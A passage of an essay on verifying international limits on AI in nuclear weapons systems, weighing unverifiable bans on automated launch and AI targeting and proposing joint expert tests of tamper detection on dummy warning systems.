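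Whether a rule is worth having without verification depends on what happens to a state that obeys it while its rival secretly breaks it. Keeping people in charge of launch decisions does a state little harm whatever its rival does, so the ban on automated launch is worth having even if nobody can verify it. (A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might disagree, and build something like Perimeter.) A state that obeyed a ban on AI targeting, however, might plan more slowly and less accurately than a rival that cheated, and its generals would have good reason to object. Limits of that kind should wait until someone can verify compliance, or remain political commitments that a state can drop quickly.

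An unverified treaty could do harm if politicians trusted it too much. If a government cut spending on a second type of warning sensor because its rival had promised not to tamper with the first, the government would be less safe than before. The treaty could discourage this by stating plainly which of its rules the parties can't verify.

Verification can also improve later. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before those of long-range ones. But improvement isn't automatic, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system after half a century. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments' positions harden. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing the methods that the nuclear test ban treaty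 later used, though he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Experts from rival states could begin by testing the hash records on a dummy warning system, with one team secretly altering the system and the other trying to detect the change. They could do this in a university laboratory, without access to a bunker.
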